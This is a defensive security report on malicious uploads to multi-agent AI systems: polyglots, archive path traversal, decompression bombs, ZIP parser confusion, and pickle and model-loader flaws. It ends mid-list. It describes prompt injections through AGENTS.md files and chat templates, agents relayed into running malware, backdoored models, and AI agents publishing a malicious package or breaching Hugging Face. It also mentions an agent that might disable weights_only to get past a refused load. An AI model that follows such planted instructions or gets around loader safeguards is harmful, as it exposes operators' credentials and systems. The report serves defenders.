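# Malicious File Uploads in Multi-Agent Systems: Disguised Programs, Serialized Payloads, and Unsafe Model and Package Files

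## What malicious uploads are and how they cause harm

A malicious file upload is a file, or a bundle of files, that an attacker gives to a computer system, expecting the system's normal handling of it to cause damage. Websites have faced this problem for as long as they have accepted uploads. An attacker might send a program disguised as a photograph, or a document built to break the software that opens it. The problem is worse in multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs divide up a task. These systems take in machine-learning models, software packages and container images, which are much closer to programs than photographs are, and they often open, install or run them without human review.

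In this report, an artifact is any file or bundle of files given to a system to use, and a loader is the program or library function that reads an artifact and turns it into a form the system can use.

### Agents, tool calls and orchestrators

A large language model (LLM) on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. An LLM agent is a model inside a program, usually called the harness, that lets it act. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes most agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this shell command". The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The loop repeats until the task is finished. Only the harness acts on the machine, using whatever permissions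 and passwords its operator gave it.

*SkillGate* (2026), a paper on malicious instruction files for coding agents, notes that these products often approve low-risk actions automatically, and that any third-party content that steers an agent gains the privileges of the developer who started the agent.

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of steps in advance. An engineer building a workflow can list every point at which the code opens a file and put a check before each one. In an agent, the model chooses the next step while the task is running, so nobody has a complete list of those points.

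An orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, tells the other agents what to do, and assembles their results, so it mostly works from their reports and seldom sees the original files.

### Where files come in

Some malicious files are uploaded by users. Park traced what happens to a file given to ChatGPT's data-analysis feature in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro. The upload starts a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. A small web server inside the container receives the file and puts it in a shared folder, where a Python session runs the model's code on it. In June 2024, Trend Micro researchers uploaded an Excel file containing a hyperlink. The Python session tried to parse it and raised an error that the web server could not handle, and the user saw only a generic failure message. A fix followed in December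 2024. The damage was slight, but the case shows that an uploaded file may pass through several layers of software.

Agents also fetch files from public registries, where developers publish packages and models. One malicious item in a registry can affect every system that pulls it, according to the *AI Artifacts* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Tool outputs are a third source, since an agent that browses the web or copies a code repository receives files it did not individually request.

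The remaining source is other agents. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an open standard for agents from different makers to exchange text, files and structured data without seeing each other's memory or tools. *Package a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for the protocol, lists what is sent for each file: a name, a MIME type (a short label for the format, such as "application/pdf") and either the bytes or an address from which the recipient can fetch them. Knowing the sender gives little assurance that the content is safe. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which one agent retrieves malicious instructions from a poisoned document store and passes them to a second agent, which executes them.

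### Four ways a file does harm

The simplest way for a malicious file to cause harm is for someone or something to run it. MITRE's *User Execution* covers cases where an attacker persuades a person to open or launch the file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a typical case from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. The repository had a description copied from a genuine OpenAI model, and its instructions told users to run a start-up script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that steals data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

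Software, like a person, can run a malicious file by mistake. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that an Anthropic model under evaluation published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and a security scanner exposed credentials by installing it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) write in *Beyond source code* that opening a software project's folder, starting a debugger or rebuilding a container can each run an attacker's commands as part of normal automation.

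In loading by design, code runs when a file is loaded, even though nobody asked to run anything. Programs store their objects as bytes and later rebuild them, which is called deserialization, and some formats allow the stored bytes to call functions during the rebuilding. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) divides model formats into code-based ones such as pickle, which store the model's code objects directly, and data-based ones such as JSON, which only describe its structure. It classes TensorFlow's SavedModel format as data-based but finds that it still allows arbitrary code execution by design. MITRE's *Embed Malware* notes that a model containing malicious code can go on working normally, so the victim may notice nothing.

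A loader flaw is a bug in software that was supposed to read only data. Digregorio and colleagues examined the loading options that machine-learning libraries advertise as secure and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. Some became the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used neural-network library. Lesser flaws let an attacker read private files, write outside the intended folder or, as with the Excel file, only cause a failure. An AI agent also broke into Hugging Face through a loader in July 2026, using a dataset that a worker (a server process that handles uploads automatically) had processed, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*.

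The last way a malicious upload can cause harm is by changing how a model or agent behaves after the file loads, even though the file is valid and the loader reads it correctly. A model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, represents this as a system with two policies and a switch T. The system acts benignly when T = 0 and as the attacker wishes when T = 1. T can depend on the current input, retrieved documents and other surroundings, stored memory, and the state of the harness. Testing the model in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a different harness.

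Plain text can also change an agent's behaviour. Coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md and follow the instructions in it. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes, with instructions to install a malicious package and send away login tokens. The researchers reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. Both agents are built to follow such files, so there was no bug to fix. The attack is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions.

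### Why changed behaviour need not mean code execution

Code execution means that the attacker's instructions run on the machine that handles the artifact, with the permissions of the process that opened it. MITRE defines the term similarly. Running a malicious file, loading a malicious pickle, or exploiting a serious flaw in a loader leads directly to code execution. The attacker can then do whatever that process can do, such as read its passwords or open network connections, without needing a model to follow malicious instructions.

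When an upload does harm by changing a model's behaviour, the machine runs only the loader's and the harness's own code, and the attacker has supplied only numbers or words. The harm depends on what the model's output is connected to, which Matsuoka illustrates with a single malicious policy in three settings. The policy may produce nothing worse than suspicious text in a chat-only product, and it may fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can reach). It becomes destructive once the harness offers a shell and cloud credentials. According to Matsuoka, a leak of secrets requires five conditions together, and removing any one prevents it: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a permitted route out, and someone able to receive the result.

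An attacker who has changed a model's behaviour can still get code executed with one more step. A Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), describes five malicious repositories that a researcher named Düzgün found among 3.27 million on Hugging Face. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers appended a Windows program to a model file, after the part that loaders read, where it stayed inactive. They also altered the template that formats the conversation, so that every reply began with a command to extract and start the program. The program could infect a computer only if the user ran that command. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for agents with terminal access, which could have run a script without any user involvement.

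Malicious code and backdoored model weights require different defences. A scan for hidden code will not find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor is not code. A sandbox can contain a malicious program, but it will let a backdoored model's wrong answer through as a normal result.

### File types and their triggers

A wheel is Python's standard package format, a ZIP archive with a fixed layout. A Docker image is a packaged file system with a command to run at startup, and a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building one. The ONNX format stores a model's parameters and represents the model as a graph of predefined mathematical operations.

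| File type | Main ways it does harm | Event that triggers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Executables | Running | Start |
| Scripts | Running; changed behaviour if an agent takes the text as instructions | Start; reading by an agent |
| Archives (ZIP, TAR) | Loader flaw, especially path traversal, in which a file name makes the unpacker write outside the intended folder | Unpack |
| Serialized objects | Loading by design (pickle); loader flaw (restricted loaders); changed behaviour if the object is a model | Load; infer |
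| Wheels | Running | Import after install, or the next start of Python |
| Docker images | Running; loader flaw in the container software | Build, unpack or start |
| PDFs | Loader flaw; loading by design in viewers that run embedded scripts; changed behaviour through text an agent reads | Open; reading by an agent |
| ONNX models | Loader flaw; changed behaviour through a backdoor | Load; infer |

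An archive also carries the risks of every file inside it. The trigger column shows which event a check must come before. Scanning a pickle after it has loaded is too late, whereas a wheel may be installed for days before a program imports it. MITRE's *Malicious Package* adds that the package may still work as advertised when it is imported.

### Automated trust decisions

An automated trust decision is a rule that lets a file through because of its declared type, source, popularity, signature or scan result. Examples are "parse anything labelled as a PDF" and "install the package with the most downloads". A system that handles thousands of files without supervision can hardly avoid such rules. But none of these signals describes what the file will do in the process that opens it, which is what the operator needs to know.

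A file's declared type is the sender's claim about its format. In the A2A protocol, for example, the sender fills in the file's name and MIME type as text. The listed source identifies the account or address that supplied the file, but an attacker may have stolen that account or registered a name that looks like a better-known one. Popularity figures are meant to show how many others downloaded the file, but they can also mislead. The fake OpenAI repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but The Hacker News reports that these numbers were probably inflated.

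A signature is stronger evidence, but it shows only that someone with a particular cryptographic key approved these exact bytes. It does not show whether the key's owner was honest or had lost control of the key.

A clean scan result means that one tool, with the rules it had that day, found nothing it recognised. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a project configuration file that security engines missed for several days after it was first submitted on 19 March 2026, and an instruction file telling agents to steal passwords that went undetected for almost two months. Both work for Google, whose own analysis tool flagged the files. They also chose the examples, which show that scanners can miss such files but not how often this happens.

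Labels also influence the people who write these rules. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-oriented names and documentation strongly affected how safe they felt. An engineer who writes "load the model if safe mode is on" is trusting the model largely because the mode is called "safe".

### An example service

Suppose a company buys models for forecasting electricity demand. Outside agents, run by firms the company has never dealt with, each submit a bundle of four files: a trained model, a Python wheel with the code that prepares its input, a Dockerfile for the environment it needs, and a PDF report on its accuracy. An intake agent identifies each file, reads the report and decides whether to pass the bundle on. An evaluator agent builds the container, installs the wheel, loads the model and measures its accuracy on data the submitter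 has not seen. It sends a score and a short summary to an orchestrator, which puts the best model into service and pays the submitter.

An attacker needs only one of the four files to succeed. The Dockerfile's commands run during the build, and the wheel's code runs on import. The model may be a pickle that runs code when loaded, or an ONNX file with a backdoor. The PDF may exploit the intake agent's parser or contain a sentence instructing the agent. Files and results pass from one stage to the next when agents trust them. The intake agent may accept a file because of its label, the evaluator may load a model because a scan found no problems, and the orchestrator may accept a score because another agent sent it.

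Attackers' first target is credentials. The evaluator probably has keys to a package registry and to cloud storage, and any code that runs in its process can read them. In the PyPI incident, the keys that the security scanner exposed were enough to give access to a security vendor's infrastructure.

The attacker may instead alter the results. Code running inside the evaluator can write any score or tamper with a rival's submission. Park showed a related attack in ChatGPT's sandbox, where a background process rewrote links in documents that the user uploaded later in the same session. A backdoored model can do harm without such access, by scoring well without tampering and then failing when the attacker wants it to.

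An attacker who controls the evaluator's messages can also reach the other agents and try to redirect the orchestrator. This can be worthwhile even if the evaluator has few permissions. In Matsuoka's analysis, an agent that can only draft text may still pass an attacker's instructions to one that holds cloud credentials.

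## Identifying a file's real type and unpacking archives

An intake system has to identify a file's type before any other program opens it, because the type determines which program opens it next and usually which scanner examines it. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Google's file-type detector, explains that antivirus services keep specialised scanners for programs, scripts and PDFs, and that running all of them on every file would take too many resources. If the intake system mistakes a script for plain text, the file may never reach the script scanner.

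### Names, declared types and bytes

The evidence about a file's type comes from its name, its declared media type and its bytes. The sender controls all three.

A file's name is the weakest evidence of its type. A file called `report.pdf.exe` is a Windows program, but Windows hides the final extension by default, so a person sees `report.pdf`. An upload check that looks for ".pdf" anywhere in the name would also accept it as a PDF. Shell commands saved as `readings.csv` appear as text in a spreadsheet, but they run if an agent passes the file to a shell. Linux uses a file's permissions and first bytes to run it, so a program needs no extension and can be called simply `VPN`.

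Sending software often infers a file's declared media type, or MIME type, from its extension, so a match between the two may not be independent evidence of the file's real type.

A file's bytes are better evidence of its type, because they are what the loader will read. Many formats begin with fixed values known as magic bytes. For example, every ordinary Windows program starts with the letters MZ. But a text file could start with the same letters, so they do not prove that a file is a program. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) consider magic bytes unsuitable for security work because an attacker can easily change them (*Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*).

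Scripts mostly lack magic bytes, so older tools identify them with hand-written patterns. Fratantonio and colleagues gave some short pieces of JavaScript to `file`, the standard Unix tool, which labelled them as plain ASCII text until the researchers removed the spaces around an equals sign. Their own tool, Magika, is a small neural network that reads 512 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file. On 1.2 million test files of 113 types, it reached an average F1 score of 99%. (F1 combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds.)

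That figure applies to undisguised files. The researchers collected samples from VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, and discarded any that an antivirus engine flagged. They acknowledge that an attacker could study the open-source model and alter a file until Magika mislabels it.

Plain text remains the hardest type to identify. Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike compared Magika with their own detector on 54 types of text file. Magika averaged 0.91 and their detector 0.98, but on the "text" class the scores fell to 0.31 and 0.79. Some of the error probably comes from the test itself, because the text files were taken from software projects and many contained code. An intake system would receive the same mixture, so it should treat files identified as plain text as possible scripts and store them where nothing will execute them.

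### Polyglots

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats at once. Polyglots are possible because programs look for their data in different parts of a file. An image viewer starts at the beginning and typically stops when the picture is complete. heise's *Archive abysses* explains that a ZIP reader traditionally starts at the end, where a closing record points to the archive's list of contents. If someone appends a ZIP archive to a PNG image, the viewer shows the picture and the ZIP reader finds the archive. A genuine PNG signature at the start of a file therefore doesn't rule out that the file is also a ZIP archive.

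Appending data this way also has legitimate uses. Self-extracting archives, for example, consist of a program with a ZIP attached, as Larson (2025) notes in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, a paper on archive security for the Python Software Foundation. Other polyglots hide the second file in the first file's comments or in unused padding, or place each file inside the other's comments.

*Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports 15 attacks that relied on polyglots, with 30 distinct samples, found by searching public threat reports. It also describes an earlier test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. Koch and colleagues suspect that the products identified the files as images and never examined the Java part, but they could not confirm this.

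In another demonstration, a single file was both a valid PDF and a valid TIFF image. It showed a payment order when opened as a PDF, and one for a larger amount when opened as a TIFF. The victim signed the PDF version. The attacker then changed only the file's extension, so the bank's computer opened it as a TIFF. The signature stayed valid because the file's bytes had not changed.

Detection is improving, but the published scores need careful interpretation. Koch and colleagues trained a neural network, PolyConv, that separated polyglots from ordinary files with an F1 of 99.2%, compared with 93.3% for the best existing tool. Their test set held 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. If polyglots are the positive class, a tool that labeled every file a polyglot would score about 97.7%. Most real uploads are ordinary files, so false alarms matter much more in practice than they do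 in this score.

A simpler remedy for images is to rebuild the file. Koch and colleagues wrote a tool that loads an image with Pillow, a Python imaging library, and writes only the picture to a new file. It disarmed all 392 image polyglots that they checked by hand. They advise running it in isolation because Pillow can have vulnerabilities. The output format also matters, because a service that converts uploads to BMP could decompress a hidden script. In one attack linked to the North Korean group Lazarus, a script was compressed inside a PNG's picture data, and the attackers' macro extracted it by converting the PNG to an uncompressed BMP.

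### Path traversal and links

Larson argues that an archive is closer to a series of instructions for changing a file system than to a folder in a single file, and most archive attacks follow from this.

Suppose an intake service unpacks each submission into its own folder, such as `/intake/job7/`. In a path traversal attack, the archive for that folder might contain an entry named `../job8/model.onnx`. The two dots mean "up one level", so an unpacker that doesn't check paths will overwrite another submitter's model. An entry with an absolute path, which starts at the root of the disk, can do the same.

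A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another location. An archive can create a link that points outside the extraction folder and then write a second entry through it, so neither name looks suspicious. Links can also leak data. If `notes.txt` is a link to a password file, an agent that reads the submission's notes will read the passwords and may quote them in its report.

These attacks have been hard to stop in Python's `tarfile` module, which unpacks TAR archives. For years, its documentation only warned programmers to inspect archives first. Many people skipped the inspection or got it wrong, according to *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a discussion on Python's forum. Python 3.12 therefore introduced extraction filters, which its developers also added to some earlier versions. The `fully_trusted` filter allows everything, `tar` blocks some dangerous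 features, and `data` is the strictest. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, `data` became the default in version 3.14 and rejects links to absolute paths or to places outside the destination.

On 3 June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* announced five flaws in the filters. The worst, CVE-2025-4517, allowed an archive to write files outside the extraction folder even with the `data` filter on. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.4 out of 10 and traces it to `realpath`, the function that works out where a path leads once its links are followed. CVE-2025-4330 and CVE-2025-4138 allowed links to point outside that folder, and CVE-2024-12718 allowed changes to the permissions or dates of files outside it. CVE-2025-4435 affected a setting that should have skipped rejected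 entries but extracted them anyway.

Larson, who posted the advisory, included a short piece of code for people who could not update, then replaced it with a corrected version 25 minutes later. Even a specialist can get this check wrong, so an intake team should run a patched Python with the `data` filter rather than write its own check. It should also refuse every archive that contains a link, since a bundle of data, models and documents rarely needs links.

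### Decompression bombs and nested archives

A decompression bomb is a small archive that expands until it fills the disk or memory. Most ZIP files use a compression method called DEFLATE, which replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier bytes. One instruction can copy at most 258 bytes, or 2,064 bits, and the shortest instruction takes 2 bits. The data can therefore expand to at most 2,064 ÷ 2 = 1,032 times its compressed size, so a 10 MB upload can become about 10.3 GB.

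Even this limit applies only to a single compressed stream. If an archive contains another archive, the ratios multiply. Larson describes a different method, in which a ZIP's list of contents refers to the same stored data thousands or millions of times, so the unpacker writes it out again each time.

| What the archive does | Expansion | Output from a 10 MB upload |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within PyPI's limit | 50 to 1 | 500 MB |
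| Uses one DEFLATE stream | up to 1,032 to 1 | up to 10.3 GB |
| Nests two DEFLATE layers | up to about 1.07 million to 1 | up to 10.7 TB |
| Refers repeatedly to the same data | over 10 million to 1 | hundreds of TB |

Limiting upload size does not prevent any of this, and neither does adding up the archive's declared sizes, because the attacker wrote those numbers. The unpacker has to count the bytes it actually produces and stop when they pass a set limit. It also needs a limit on the number of files, since a million empty files can exhaust a file system while taking up almost no space.

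Unpacking and identifying files also need time limits. CVE-2025-8194, another `tarfile` flaw, allowed an archive to send the reader back to an earlier position, making it loop forever. Identification tools can also hang. In Fratantonio and colleagues' speed test, one archive caused `exiftool`, a popular metadata reader, to hang indefinitely.

Nesting hides files as well as multiplying their size. Koch and colleagues trace an infection by IcedID, a program that steals banking details, to a password-protected ZIP attached to an email. The ZIP contained a disk image, which held a hidden program and a polyglot help file that launched it. A scanner without the password could not open the ZIP, and one that opened only the ZIP would have found just a disk image. An intake system should open layers up to a fixed depth, often one or two, and reject anything nested more deeply or locked.

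### When two programs read the same ZIP differently

A ZIP archive describes each stored file in two places, a local header before the file's data and a central directory at the end of the archive. The two descriptions should match, but the format doesn't enforce this. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 ZIP readers in 19 programming languages by generating unusual archives and comparing the results. Almost every pair of readers interpreted at least one archive differently. The paper sorts these differences into 14 types and shows how they were used to get past email security gateways and to alter signed Java files that still passed a signature check.

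Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that when two programs parse the same file differently, each may look free of bugs by itself. This makes the problem hard to find by testing programs one at a time. The mismatch also creates a check-to-use gap, where what was checked differs from what is later used. If the scanner reads the central directory and the installer reads the local headers, the scanner can approve one set of files while the installer writes another.

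This was possible in uv, a popular installer for Python wheels, which are ZIP archives. Versions up to 0.8.5 read each archive from front to back and never compared the entries with the central directory. According to the advisory text that Miggo reproduces, an attacker could build an archive that unpacked to harmless files in one installer and malicious files in another, and could choose which installer to target. Checking the archive's digest, the cryptographic hash that identifies its exact bytes, would not have helped, because both installers would receive the same archive. Astral, the company that makes uv, fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-54368) in version 0.8.6 and reported that no malicious ZIPs had been found on PyPI.

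PyPI responded by refusing ambiguous archives at upload. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) lists the grounds for rejection:

- invalid record or framing information
- duplicate file names
- a mismatch between the local headers and the central directory
- extra data after the end, or more than one closing record
- a wrong value in the record that locates the end of a large archive

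PyPI also began emailing maintainers whose wheels did not match their own RECORD file, a list of the wheel's contents that installers are supposed to check but mostly ignore. It planned to start rejecting such wheels on 1 February 2026.

This strictness caused little disruption. Among the 15,000 most downloaded projects, 13,468 published wheels, and only eight had problems with the ZIP format or the RECORD file. A private intake service could probably adopt the same rules without turning away many honest submitters. But it cannot assume its antivirus product already applies them. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) describes a ZIP technique that got malware past nearly every common product.

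The surest way to avoid different readings of an archive is to unpack it only once. The service scans the extracted files and gives later agents those files, never the original archive. Larson describes a digest from the Go language that suits this approach, because it hashes each extracted file and then hashes the resulting list. Unlike a digest of the archive, it changes if another program extracts different contents. It doesn't cover links or empty folders, which is another reason to refuse links.

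### When an agent downloads and runs a file itself

These checks are useless if an agent can fetch and run a file without going through intake. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, February 2025) tested this on Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a whole desktop, and on MultiOn, which worked in a web browser.

The researchers told the agent that the file was a VPN client and asked it to download the file and connect. They had planted Reddit posts that sent the agent to another website to finish the task. That website had a download button and similar instructions, and the researchers deliberately made it look suspicious to see whether the agent would notice. Computer Use ran on Linux inside a container, and the file was a real executable. In all 10 trials in which the agent reached the Reddit post, it downloaded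 and ran the file. MultiOn went offline before the researchers could count its results, but in earlier trials it had reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF.

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the trials did not measure how often an agent would come across the post on its own. The agents tested are also old, so the result does not estimate the rate for current ones.

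A companion experiment in the same paper, on stealing credit card numbers, suggests why the attack worked. Computer Use gave up the numbers in 10 of 10 trials when it reached the malicious site through Reddit, and in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the address directly. The agent seems to have trusted the site because a familiar one had sent it there.

Li and colleagues recommend a list of trusted domains and a user's confirmation before any download. The harness can also save every download to the intake queue without execute permission, so that whether an unchecked file runs no longer depends on the agent's judgement.

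### An intake procedure

Each check limits what the next one has to handle, so their order matters. The forecasting company described earlier could use the following procedure.

1. **Limit the size.** Count bytes as the upload arrives and cut it off at the limit. Store the file under a name that the service generates, in a place where nothing can execute it.
2. **Identify the type from the content.** Run the detector with a time limit, then compare its answer with the name and the declared type. Reject the file if they conflict. A wheel that the detector calls a ZIP is not a conflict, so the service needs a short table of acceptable pairs.
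3. **Check the type against an allowlist.** Accept only the types that this stage needs. Reject unknown types and password-protected archives, even if a scanner finds nothing wrong with them.
4. **Parse the file strictly, or convert it.** Read the whole file with a parser for the expected format, and reject unexplained data before, after or between its parts. Rebuild images from their pixels. For ZIPs, apply PyPI's rules. Do this in an isolated process, because the parser may itself have a flaw.
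5. **Extract into a new, empty folder.** Refuse links, absolute paths, names containing `..`, and names that would collide, including those that differ only in capital letters. Count output bytes, files, depth and time, and delete the whole folder if any of them passes its limit.

Each extracted file then goes back to step 2. The counts must carry over between layers, or an attacker could reset them by putting another archive inside the first.

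## Loading serialized objects

After the intake service identifies and unpacks a submission, a program has to load it. Loading a trained model, a cached result or an agent's saved state usually means deserializing it. A pickle file can make Python call functions while rebuilding the object, so checking the finished object is too late to stop those calls.

### A pickle is a small program

A pickle contains a list of instructions, called opcodes, which Python carries out one at a time. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on loading pickles safely, describes the part of Python that does this as a virtual machine. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, where it adds and removes items only at the top. After the last instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack to the application.

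Most opcodes only build data. In an example from Python's *pickletools* documentation, the pickle for the pair (1, 2) uses one opcode to push 1, another to push 2, and a third to join them. But some opcodes import a function by name, and others call it. The pickle below calls `len`, Python's built-in length function, on the word "hello".

| Opcode | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
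| PROTO 3 | Notes the version of the format | empty |
| GLOBAL `builtins len` | Imports the module `builtins` and pushes its function `len` | `len` |
| BINUNICODE `"hello"` | Pushes the word | `len`, `"hello"` |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the word as a list of arguments | `len`, `("hello",)` |
| REDUCE | Removes both items, calls `len("hello")` and pushes the answer | `5` |
| STOP | Returns the top item to the application | empty |

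The function is called at REDUCE, but the application receives nothing until STOP. It then gets only the number 5, with no sign that a function ran. If the pickle had named `print` instead, the word would have appeared on the screen before the application received anything. An attacker's pickle works the same way but names a function that runs shell commands. An application that loads a file, checks whether the result is a forecasting model, and discards anything else will therefore reject the attacker's file only after running the attacker's command.

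The feature has a legitimate use in rebuilding objects that need more than a copy of their stored values. A Python class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which supplies a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes both into the file and makes the call on loading. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a model that needs a function to read its weights from a separate file. The format does not require the function to have anything to do with the object.

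Python's *pickle* documentation explains that a pickle stores a function's name but not its code, so the code must already exist on the machine that loads the file. This makes malicious pickles hard to recognise, because the file may contain no malware in the usual sense, only the name of an ordinary Python function and a line of text to pass to it. The documentation tells programmers never to unpickle data from an untrusted source.

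### Where pickles turn up

Many machine-learning model files are pickle files under another name. *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article by the security company Trail of Bits, attributes this to convenience: pickle comes with Python, handles custom objects, and lets developers stop and restart training. Older PyTorch checkpoints (saved copies of a model in the most widely used research framework) are pickles, and so are many models from scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models. Joblib and cloudpickle, two common ways of saving scikit-learn models, carry the same risk as pickle.

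Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the loading options in five popular frameworks. The table lists the main ones, including XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees.

| Loading option | What the file contains | Protection during loading |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | Pickle | None |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | Pickle | Restricted loader |
| scikit-learn with pickle, joblib or cloudpickle | Pickle | None |
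| scikit-learn with Skops | JSON in a ZIP archive | The user approves unfamiliar types |
| Keras `.keras` file, safe mode on | JSON in a ZIP archive | Refuses stored Python code |
| Keras `.h5` file (older format) | Model data, possibly with stored Python code | Depends on the Keras version |
| XGBoost, model only | JSON | The file holds no executable code |
| XGBoost with training settings | Pickle | None |

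A file's extension does not reliably show whether it contains a pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found that one of Hugging Face's scanners relied on the extension and labelled a malicious pickle "not a pickle". Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced as a secure way to share scikit-learn models, had a related problem. Its tool for writing a model's description loaded the model first, and silently switched to joblib if the file was not a ZIP archive (CVE-2025-54886). Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission to switch to joblib.

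Pickle remains common despite safer formats. Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models. Repositories with pickle models were downloaded over 2.1 billion times a month. Many also offered the model as safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, but kept the pickle for older software. People who adapt a model published in a safe format sometimes add a pickle of their training settings. An intake service should therefore check every file in a bundle and delete the pickle if the same weights are available in a safer format.

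Few of these pickles are known to be malicious. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes*, a study from the same year cited by Digregorio and colleagues, monitored the site for three months and found 91, along with several poisoned dataset scripts. Both counts are minimums because they include only what the searchers could recognise. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These totals are much larger, but they are not counts of malicious models, because a harmless model can also have a suspicious feature.

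### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `weights_only` option still reads a pickle, but with a loader that rejects most function names. The loader allows tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights), simple values such as text and numbers, and a short list of PyTorch functions needed to rebuild them. If the pickle names anything else, the loader stops with an error before calling it. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

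The restriction has a drawback, because a user who loads only the weights still needs the code that defines the model's structure. Digregorio and colleagues point out that a user who takes this code from an unverified source faces the original risk again. In the forecasting example, the submitter's wheel would probably supply that code, so the evaluator would still import the submitter's code even if it loaded the weights file with `weights_only`.

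The restricted loader also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would reject. Some library developers have responded by disabling the loader. The text-analysis library Flair does this in its own loading function because its models need functions outside PyTorch's list. A developer who calls Flair's function gets no protection from PyTorch's new default and may never see the setting that removed it.

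An agent that writes its own loading code could make the same choice. If the loader refuses a model, an obvious next step is to retry with `weights_only=False`. The operator should set `weights_only=True` in a loading tool that the agent cannot edit, and treat a refusal as grounds for rejecting the file.

The loader itself has also had serious flaws. The advisory *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (OSV, 2025) reports that a malicious model could run code even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affects PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, and *CVE-2025-32434* (OSV, 2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, noted that PyTorch's documentation described the option as safe, so people were using it specifically to avoid this kind of attack. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, so older versions need upgrading even if the option is set by hand.

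Version 2.6 is no longer recent enough either. Zhou found another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes. The restricted loader did not check that certain opcodes for setting dictionary items were applied to a dictionary, or that a stored array's declared size matched its data. A crafted file could use either mistake to corrupt memory and possibly run code. A list of permitted functions doesn't prevent this, because the attack can begin without calling a forbidden one. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. On 30 January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed its exploitation as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). But Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in its "trixie" release as vulnerable, so a team that installs PyTorch from its operating system may have the restricted loader on by default and still be exposed.

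### Keras safe mode and Skops

Keras has a harder problem to solve than PyTorch because a `.keras` file is meant to restore the whole model, including its structure, without separate code. The file's main component is a JSON file that describes the layers and how they connect. The risk arises when Keras turns names in the JSON into Python objects. Reading untrusted JSON does not in itself allow code execution, according to Python's documentation.

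Lambda layers can hold arbitrary Python code. Safe mode, which is on by default, refuses to load that code. Digregorio and colleagues tested whether this was enough against a fairly weak attacker. The attacker can write or alter a model file and deliver it through a public site or directly to the victim, but cannot access the victim's machine or change its settings. The attack succeeds if loading the file runs code of the attacker's choice.

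They found three ways to do it:

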